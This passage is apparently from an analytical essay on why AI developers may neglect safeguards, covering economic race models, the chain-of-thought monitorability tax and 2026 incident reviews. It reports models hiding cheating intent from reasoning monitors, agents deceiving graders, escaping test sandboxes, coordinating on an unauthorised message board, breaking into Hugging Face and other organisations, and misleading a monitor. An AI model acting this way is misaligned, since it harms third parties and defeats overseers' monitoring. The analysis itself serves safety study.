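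OpenAI has since done more to mark pictures and video. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* describes adding a signed record of origin to the output of its image generators and its video model, Sora. maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool* reports that the company also adopted Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark for images. Starting with images fits OpenAI's account of where the risks are greatest. It also fits the commercial explanation, since many users have a reason to hide that AI wrote their essay, and perhaps fewer to hide that it drew their picture.

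The case is weaker evidence for neglect than the *Journal*'s headline, "There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT. OpenAI Hasn't Released It", suggests. The tool catches careless cheats but misses determined ones, so it only partly satisfies premise 1, and even a company with no interest in revenue could reasonably have hesitated over false accusations. The survey recorded what people said they would do, which may overstate how many would have done it. The case does show that OpenAI measured the expected loss of users, that this loss was large, and that its staff weighed it. Willison adds that a cheat can switch to another company's model. A watermark on one product therefore achieves less than a watermark on all of them, while its maker bears the full commercial cost.

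### The price of readable reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring requires computing power to run the monitor. It also requires the developer to avoid training methods and designs that would make the reasoning less informative, even when they would improve the product. OpenAI researchers call this sacrifice the monitorability tax.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed why a developer might be reluctant to leave a safety monitor out of the training reward. They trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat. In one version, the reward also depended on a monitor that read the model's reasoning. Early in training, the model became more capable without cheating more. With further training, it learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning and went on cheating. A developer that keeps the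 monitor out of the reward gives up the early improvement to keep a monitor it can trust later.

Baker and colleagues list other reasons a developer might be tempted to alter a model's reasoning. Customers may want to see the reasoning, but a developer that shows it will want it to follow the rules that apply to published answers, and training the model to do this could hide any harmful intentions. Shorter reasoning is faster and cheaper, but gives the monitor less to read. Baker and colleagues conclude that developers may have to accept slightly weaker models or more expensive computation.

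OpenAI's 2025 evaluations of chain-of-thought monitorability examined how much capability a developer gives up by using a model that is easier to monitor. The researchers trained a family of models, varying the computing used in initial training about a hundredfold, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning in mathematics, science and programming. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it used more computing. Using that extra computing to let the larger model reason for longer would have produced a slightly more capable system. OpenAI concludes that a developer could get much better monitoring for a small loss of capability. However, it trained each model only once and didn't count the extra time users might wait for an answer.

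OpenAI has accepted part of this cost. Pachocki says the company hid the chain of thought from users when it launched its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to protect it from pressure to look acceptable. A secondary reason was to stop others from training their own models on it. Users lost the ability to see the chain of thought, but hiding it also protected a trade secret, so the net commercial cost is unclear.

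Developers who accept the tax may also get less in return than they used to. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on chain-of-thought monitoring less and less, because models now mix their reasoning with communication that needs supervision, have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the GPT-6 Astra system card, which reports that the model is less monitorable than earlier ones. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another cause, so a developer may lose readable reasoning even without training on it directly.

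Developers can also make mistakes. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training, and concluded that this was unlikely to have done substantial damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

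### What developers adopt if they adopt what pays

A developer that considers only its own accounts will adopt a technique when

**v + sh > c**

where v is what the technique adds to the product's commercial value, h is the harm it prevents, s is the share of that harm the developer would have borne, and c is the cost. If s is small, the decision depends mostly on v and c. The table uses invented figures in millions of dollars a year and assumes that the developer would have borne a fifth of the harm. Its second row is the monitor from the earlier example.

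| Technique | Commercial value | Harm prevented | Cost | Developer's net gain | Everyone's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training that also makes the model more helpful | 20 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| Monitor that customers don't notice | 0 | 30 | 10 | −4 | 20 |
| The same monitor, valued by some customers | 5 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 25 |

The developer adopts the helpful training and leaves off the unnoticed monitor, although the monitor prevents six times as much harm and would do more good overall. (The last column counts commercial value as a real gain, not as business taken from a competitor.) If developers choose this way, they will use the techniques that bring in business, some of which will also happen to prevent a great deal of harm. A fairly small commercial benefit can change the decision, as the third row shows.

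Delaney and colleagues partially tested this by collecting 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorting them by approach. They considered whether each approach would help a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful. The table gives the number of papers on each approach and summarises their view of whether it would make products more useful.

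| Approach | Papers | Effect on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | Much more helpful models |
| Interpreting a model's internal workings | 19 | Indirect, possibly significant |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Opens up higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Some lessons for improving capability |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Could limit capability and economic value |
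| Honesty | 3 | Much more reliable models |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little benefit soon |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little, beyond wider deployment |
| Building misaligned models for study | 1 | Little |
| Safety among interacting systems | 0 | Valuable as agents spread |
| Controlling systems that may be misaligned | 0 | Little, beyond wider deployment |

The four most popular approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers, and the most popular one has the clearest commercial benefit. Companies published little on power-seeking, and some remedies for it would make an agent less able to pursue goals and so less valuable. But they also published only three papers in total on honesty and multi-agent safety, although both would improve products. They published 19 on interpretability, although its benefits to customers are mostly indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's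 values and history may explain much of that work, but their analysis of incentives leaves out company values.

Commercial value therefore seems to explain some of the pattern but leaves much of it unexplained. The study also doesn't show whether companies favor the approaches that reduce risk most, because it doesn't estimate how much risk each one removes. It counts publications, which may not match the methods a company uses. The count also missed relevant DeepMind work on interacting systems that fell outside the search criteria. The same team counted the papers and judged the incentives, which makes it easier to find an incentive that fits each count.

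Their prediction about control, in the last row of the table, has been fairly accurate so far. Control means restraining a system on the assumption that it may be misaligned, for instance by having a weaker but trusted model check its work. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on it by the three companies but expected more research if outside researchers showed that it was promising. By 2026 OpenAI was running an extensive system that monitored its models' reasoning and actions. One reason may be that control can let a company use systems it would otherwise have to keep switched off, so a technique that once had almost no commercial value can become necessary as models become more dangerous.

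### Which costs can fall

Christiano's second approach offers a hopeful reply to the neglect argument. If engineers make safeguards cheap enough, even a developer that ignores harm to others will have little reason to leave them off. Some techniques have already become much cheaper. Alignment training, for example, was shortened from nine months to three. Monitoring can become cheaper too, since the monitor needn't be as expensive as the system it watches. Baker and colleagues found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a stronger model. OpenAI also found that asking a model follow-up questions about what it had done gave monitors more information. A developer can limit the cost of the extra computing by asking these questions only in suspicious cases.

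Past savings carry over only to a point. Leike expected that more capable models would eventually need new alignment methods, because people would struggle to judge their answers, and developers would then have to build new infrastructure. Even if the price of computing halves, a monitor that adds 20% to the bill will still add 20%. It will cost half as many dollars, but a competitor without one will keep the same proportional advantage.

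Improving a safeguard won't remove all of its drawbacks for the developer, because some come from its purpose. Even a much better filter will sometimes block a security engineer along with an attacker, because both may make the same request. The developer can check identities, but that adds work and puts off some customers. Similarly, a more accurate watermark would reassure users who fear being falsely accused of using AI, but it would give users who want to hide their use of AI more reason to leave.

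Discovering a danger can also hurt the developer. Delaney and colleagues point out that when a company builds misaligned models to study them, the results may encourage regulation, and a court may be more likely to find the company negligent if it knew how its product could fail. More efficient research would produce this evidence sooner.

Faster computers can shorten a test, but some evidence comes only from watching a system in use for weeks, and each week of delay costs the developer more as the product becomes more valuable. How much a developer loses by waiting also depends on whether its competitors wait. Competitors mattered for the watermark too. In its survey, OpenAI asked users what they would do if a rival didn't have one.

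## How competition changes the choice of safety level

Premise 3 is that a developer pays for a safeguard but gets only part of the benefit. This can be true even of a company with no competitors. Competition adds a separate pressure, because time and computing power used for safety could have helped the developer reach the market first. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of both effects, and the models don't all imply that competition makes products less safe.

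### What the market pays for

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from the economics of product safety. If a company and its customers both know how much harm a product is likely to do, customers will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it, so preventing accidents brings in revenue. In a well-functioning market with perfect information, a company that cares only about profit should therefore spend the right amount on safety.

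Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that AI falls well short of these conditions. Most buyers of a complex AI model can't judge its safety, just as airline passengers can't judge the safety of aviation software. Buyers could wait to see which systems cause accidents, but that works poorly when an accident is irreversible. Developers also struggle to measure the risks, and an overconfident developer will unintentionally spend too little on safety. Many of the people at risk aren't customers, so they can't influence developers by refusing to buy. For example, Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 vehicles in 2018 because of a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians as well as drivers.

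How far companies fall short depends on how much society ought to spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from what people will pay to lower their own risk of dying, about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% chance of death. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if we give no weight to the welfare of future generations. A developer can't easily charge for that protection, since it covers everyone whether or not they buy anything.

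To study a worst case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit. They say they don't find this plausible, because staff and investors also care whether a product hurts people.

### A race between two firms

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early formal model of an AI race, and later papers still use it as a point of comparison. It works as follows:

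1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels have no effect.
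5. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds.

The number e measures the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

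In an example with two firms, A and B, µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither firm knows its own or the other's capability. A's payoff is its safety level multiplied by its chance of winning. If A's safety level is lower than B's by d, A wins with probability 1 − (1 − d)²/2. If it is higher by d, A wins with probability (1 − d)²/2.

| A's safety level | A's chance of winning if B chooses 1.0 | A's payoff | A's chance of winning if B chooses 0.5 | A's payoff |
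|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.500 | 12.5% | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 0.544 | 24.5% | 0.196 |
| 0.6 | 82% | 0.492 | 40.5% | 0.243 |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 0.438 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 0.4 | 92% | 0.368 | 59.5% | 0.238 |

If both firms begin at complete safety, each has a payoff of 0.5. A can raise its payoff to 0.544 by cutting its safety level to 0.8, and B has the same incentive. Each cut gives the other firm a reason to cut again, until both safety levels reach 0.5. At that point, neither firm gains by raising or lowering its level. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each firm's payoff is half what it was at complete safety.

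To find the general solution, Armstrong and colleagues consider a tiny cut in safety, ε. It raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, so the team loses ε/n. Gain and loss are equal when

**s = µ/(en)**

and if µ is at least en, teams choose complete safety.

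Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in this model. Suppose everyone knows every team's capability, and the strongest team leads the second by Δ. The second team could overtake by setting its safety Δ below the leader's, but this is worth the risk only if the leader's safety is above Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e and wins. With two teams and µ = e = 1, the average lead is a third, so the average safety level is also a third and the chance of disaster is 67%.

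The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity and a greater role for skill both lower the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters greatly. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. For example, at e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

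This model has no customers or bystanders, so it leaves out the externality in premise 3. At e = 1, a firm that loses the race is no worse off if a disaster happens. The firms' low safety therefore comes entirely from competing for the prize, and any harm to the public would be a further harm that neither firm considers.

### When firms can rely on each other to be careful

Both firms in the example would gain from an agreement to stay completely safe. Askell and colleagues set out when a firm would keep to one. Let p be the probability it assigns to the other firm being careful. Its own payoff is a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and d if both are careless. Being careful is the better choice when

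**pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d**

This yields five factors that favour cooperation. The last column gives the values for the two-firm race if each firm must choose a safety level of either 1.0 or 0.5.

| Factor | What it means | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The firm thinks the other will probably be careful | p |
| Shared upside | Both do well if both are careful | a = 0.500 |
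| Low exposure | A careful firm loses little if the other is careless | b = 0.125 |
| Low advantage | A careless firm gains little from the other's care | c = 0.438 |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both are careless | d = 0.250 |

With these payoffs, a firm should be careful if it thinks the other firm is more than 67% likely to be careful too. If carelessness also costs a firm 0.1 in lost customers, fines or damages, this threshold falls to 13%. Market pressure, liability and regulation can all support cooperation by changing the payoffs in this way.

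Small cuts in safety are harder to prevent than large ones. If two firms choose between safety levels of 1.0 and 0.8, each does better by choosing 0.8 whatever the other does (0.544 against 0.500 if the other chooses 1.0, and 0.400 against 0.320 if it chooses 0.8). Trusting the other firm to be careful therefore doesn't remove the incentive to cut. Real firms can make small cuts too, because safety spending comes in degrees. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that dividing companies into cooperators and defectors is too simple, since it may be unclear whether a company is keeping its side of an agreement, and a company may neglect safety without foreseeing the consequences.

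Companies also interact repeatedly, which makes it easier for them to cooperate on safety. A company that is careful early on can earn trust, and one that isn't can expect its rivals to retaliate. Repeated interaction can also destroy trust, as each company responds to the other's falling confidence. Cooperation is harder when the leading companies are close together, because each has more to gain from speeding up slightly.

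The analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues note that this may not hold for AI. Companies that enter later can learn from the leader's research, and they know more about customers and regulation. Some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of going first.

### More rivals and a bigger prize

In 2026 economists began to study how the structure of the industry affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms,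 a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, meaning that the probability-weighted losses exceed the probability-weighted gains. In smaller markets, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

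A firm can rationally join a race even when it would be better off if nobody raced. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe and that its rivals will create a 20% chance of one whatever it does. If the firm stays out, its expected value is −20. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 25%, but the firm has an even chance of a prize worth 30 if no catastrophe occurs. Its expected value is then −25 + (0.75 × 0.5 × 30), or about −14, so it joins.

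In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Firms in a small market can spend the extra money on safety as well as speed, but in a crowded market it makes AGI more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms.

If a firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and everyone may gain. In the two-firm race, if B binds itself to complete safety, A's best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. B then wins only a third of the time, but its AI never causes a disaster, so its payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. A's payoff rises to 0.54, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The commitment has to be binding because, once A has settled on 0.82, B could raise its payoff to 0.43 by dropping back to about 0.7, and A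 would know this in advance.

One firm's restraint does much less in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) than in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Gan models three labs that choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable, while their safety effort stays fixed. Going slowly still helps because it gives safety research more time to catch up. But when one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow down only part of the way. Any of the labs can also cause a catastrophe, so a careful lab removes only its own contribution to the danger. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a careful firm makes the world safe whenever it wins, because only the winner can cause a disaster.

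Gan also separates two reasons for racing that premise 3 combines. A lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates (the externality), and it wants to beat its rivals to the prize. In the main scenario, the three labs pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize first, while the externality remains, closes over 90% of that gap. This share depends on the order of removal because the two reasons strengthen each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

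These percentages are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes the contest is just strong enough to make labs devote half their computing power to research. Gan therefore calculates how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but doesn't measure its actual strength. If Gan is roughly right, though, much of the pressure to race would remain even if developers had to pay for the harm they cause.

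### Whether rivals can see each other slow down

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous. In their 2013 model, a team that knows a rival's capability can tell how much risk it needs to take to win, but it can't reward the rival for holding back because each team chooses only once. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh suggest the opposite, because the firms in their models act over time and can respond to each other.

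*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and development carries a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If that risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does. When each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, the technology never advances beyond a certain point. At that point, a firm left as the only developer would choose to stop, so either firm can stop first and be confident that its rival will follow.

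If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. When each firm thinks its rival is fairly likely to be reckless and never stop, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust between the firms, detecting a stop faster can even do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

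*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and restart development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. Firms race if the danger is slight, because it reduces their expected profits only a little, and they keep pace with safety research if the danger is great. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

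Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them, because a firm that stops holding back can build a longer lead before its rival responds. This is another reason to worry about internal deployment.

### Competition for customers

Races are only one kind of competition. In Tsoy's supply chain, the firms building products on a language model might be travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or a regulator fines it. Each agency can reduce such accidents by collecting more data for safety training.

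Competing firms invest more in safety than is best for the industry's profit, because fewer accidents lower a firm's costs and let it take sales from the others. The firm counts those sales as a gain, but they cancel out across the industry. One example has five firms selling fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's substitutability measure, which runs from 0 to 1), with accident costs that halve when safety data doubles. The formulas imply that the amount of effective safety data each firm's model receives is then about 53% higher than would be best for the industry's profit.

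That doesn't mean the firms are more careful than is good for everyone else, because the industry's profit doesn't include harm to consumers. Adding competitors also doesn't always increase safety, because it lowers each firm's profit and so reduces what the firm gains from extra safety.

The developer of the underlying model has weaker incentives to invest in safety, because it invests first and then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies together might be willing to pay for more safety, but they have no way to do so because each negotiates separately. However, the developer's investment benefits every agency at once, so the developer may invest more as the number of agencies grows.

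### Why the models disagree

| Model | Who gains from getting ahead | Who suffers when something goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner; losers' payoffs depend on enmity | Every team | More teams usually mean less safety |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Mainly the first firm to reach AGI | Every firm | More firms mean more speed and less safety |
| Gan | Labs that arrive earlier have a better chance of the prize | Every lab | Labs go much faster than under a common rule |
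| Fudenberg and Koh's two models | The leader earns more, but both firms keep earning | Both firms | Firms may hold back if the danger is great and they can see each other |
| Tsoy | Firms with lower costs sell more | The firm whose product caused the accident | Competing firms invest more than maximises industry profit |

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what happens to the losers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the winner gets a substantial prize and anyone who comes later gets little. It finds a "suicide region" in which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. A firm that would lose almost everything by coming second has little reason to fear a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms go on earning after they stop, so both have something to protect. In Tsoy's market,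 no firm wins outright, and a company can't make up for a faulty chatbot by being first.

The models also differ in who bears the harm. An agency in Tsoy's model bears the harm from its own accidents, so it can protect itself by being careful. In the race models, a firm can suffer from a disaster that someone else caused, so its own care protects it only partly. Liability could narrow this difference. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that well-designed private liability would deter unsafe deployment even when the worst outcome is existential, because the same failures that could cause a catastrophe could also cause smaller disasters that a company would have to pay for.

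Tsoy's result also depends on someone noticing accidents and tracing them to the right firm, since otherwise the firm would neither lose reputation nor be fined. If buyers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, competition rewards the features they can see, and safety work that delays those features puts a firm at a disadvantage. The race models mostly leave out customers, so they can't show how much informed buyers would restrain a race.

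One developer can face both kinds of competition. It may spend heavily to stop its chatbot from insulting customers, as Tsoy's analysis would suggest, but leave a training run unmonitored because no customer would know. Premise 3 is therefore especially strong for safeguards that buyers can't observe. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, so it gives no reason to expect competition to prevent them.

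### An experiment with human players

Mathematical models rely on assumptions about how firms behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually earned more points immediately. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest by the end received 100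 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

Unsafe choices also created a risk of a setback, which wiped out the winner's earnings. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Even with the 90% maximum, a player could gain by choosing Unsafe once. In a nine-round game against an opponent who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice won the prize with a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected 99 points. Two players who always chose Safe got 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each.

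The results didn't support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90% (standardised difference, Cohen's d = −0.03). Their attitude to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference from the other two groups (d = 0.34 and 0.32).

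Fernández Domingos and Han then explored the data for other patterns, the clearest of which was that participants copied their opponents. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that laggards cut corners, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34% in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). Leaving out each participant's first choice in the game reduced this to 27%, and it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). The pattern also reversed among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent. In simpler versions of the analysis that didn't separate these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything,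 slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The effect is plausible, but this experiment gives it only tentative support.

A laboratory game lets researchers control the payoffs and test whether people respond to a rival's conduct as assumed in the models. This game suggests that they do, although players' copying of their opponents is only an association and may not be causal. The game can't show how often companies neglect safeguards. Players risked a few pounds over about 20 minutes, knew the exact odds and could see every choice their opponent made. A company has a board, staff, regulators and a reputation, and often can't see whether a competitor has switched its monitor on.

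The experiment also provides little evidence about the two causes in dispute. Every participant had one opponent and the same prize, so there was no group without competition to compare them with. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so nobody could pass the harm on to others, whereas developers can, according to premise 3.

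## When working safeguards were not switched on

The race models predict that developers will sometimes leave working safeguards off, but they can't show whether developers actually do. Incident reports from 2026 provide more direct evidence. After their AI systems broke into other organisations' computers during tests, OpenAI and Anthropic checked which safeguards had been running and which of the others would have helped.

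A developer neglects a technique if it has the technique, has good reason to think it works, and doesn't apply it, whatever the reason. A developer may deliberately remove a safeguard that would spoil a test. Staff may overlook a gap or be too rushed to close it. Or the company may decide that the safeguard is too burdensome while its rivals are close behind. Premises 2 and 3 describe only this last reason, so an incident can confirm that neglect happens without confirming the argument's explanation for it.

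### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release.

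The table combines that account with OpenAI's technical report on the incident. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before its task.

| Safeguard | State during the test | OpenAI's later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | On | Failed because of previously unknown software flaws |
| Network security monitoring | On | Raised alerts from 27 June |
| Classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work | Off on purpose | Would have flagged the models' outputs in this test |
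| System prompt and surrounding software from customer products | Simpler version in use | Can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold |
| Second model that reviews risky actions | Off | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined |
| Chain-of-thought monitors | Off for these evaluations | The August version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |

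The chain-of-thought monitors are the clearest case of neglect. OpenAI had published strong evidence for the method in 2025 and was already monitoring many of its frontier training runs and a significant majority of its internal use of coding agents. But it did not use the monitors on the ExploitGym runs. There would have been ample evidence for them to detect, since OpenAI found that the models' reasoning was highly explicit about trying to deceive the automated graders.

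The finding about the day's warning applies to the monitoring system that OpenAI was running in late August. By then, the company's monitors were connected to alerts that page researchers and security engineers. If OpenAI had only extended its July monitors to these evaluations, they might have recorded the misconduct without alerting anyone.

OpenAI describes the experiments behind the 100-fold figure as preliminary, and it designed the test for them after the incident. Even so, an effect of that size would matter a great deal. If 5% of runs in the simpler setup included an attack on systems outside the test, one pass through ExploitGym's 898 tasks would produce about 45 such attacks. A hundredfold reduction would cut that to about one attack in every two passes.

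The incident is also a real example of danger concentrated in a small part of a system's activity. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up work. Agents were also more likely to join these discussions when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

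### Warnings that OpenAI did not act on

OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble well before the breach. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

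On 5 July, after the agents overloaded a shared internal service, another alert led responders to take that service offline and revoke the agents' credentials. The leaders handling the response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although other staff had already noticed it twice. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. They reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. OpenAI stopped the evaluation only after a further alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

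These events make the retrospective finding less reassuring. An extra day's warning helps only if someone acts on it, and the breach came two weeks after the 27 June alert. In the three-factor formula, this is a failure of fidelity, because the response failed even though the detector worked.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in its response to early warnings contributed to the breach.

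The published accounts don't establish why the staff made these decisions. In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The outside investigation doesn't supply that reasoning either. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period began after the first three warnings. The on-call staff may have thought the activity was harmless, or may have been reluctant to interrupt an expensive run.

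METR tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents more broadly and reported in October 2026 that the system in use in July had gaps.

### Anthropic's test environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, a review it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the runs, which made up three incidents, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. In the most serious case, a model gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data.

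The first search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe, so such incidents were very rare.

The agents at OpenAI had defeated a working barrier, whereas in Anthropic's tests part of the barrier was missing. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that had built the environments, the models had internet access even though they were told in their instructions that they had none. Anthropic believed it had isolated the models as planned. A check before each run could have revealed the problem.

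Monitoring could have revealed it too. Anthropic acknowledges that its security work in the spring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but its automated reviews generally covered only a sample of transcripts, after the runs had finished.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Two of the three incidents happened in one run each, so a review of a random tenth of all transcripts would have had a 10% chance of including each of them. The third involved four runs, and the chance of including at least one of those would have been 34%. Even if the review had included an incident, the attack would already have been over.

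Anthropic later tested which safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. The classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. A new set of live monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

A new monitor that reads chains of thought after the fact did less well. It missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation. Running that monitor on all activity would still not have caught the incident. Some of the gap in protection therefore comes from safeguards that don't work well enough, even in an incident that looks at first like simple neglect.

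### Lapses during training

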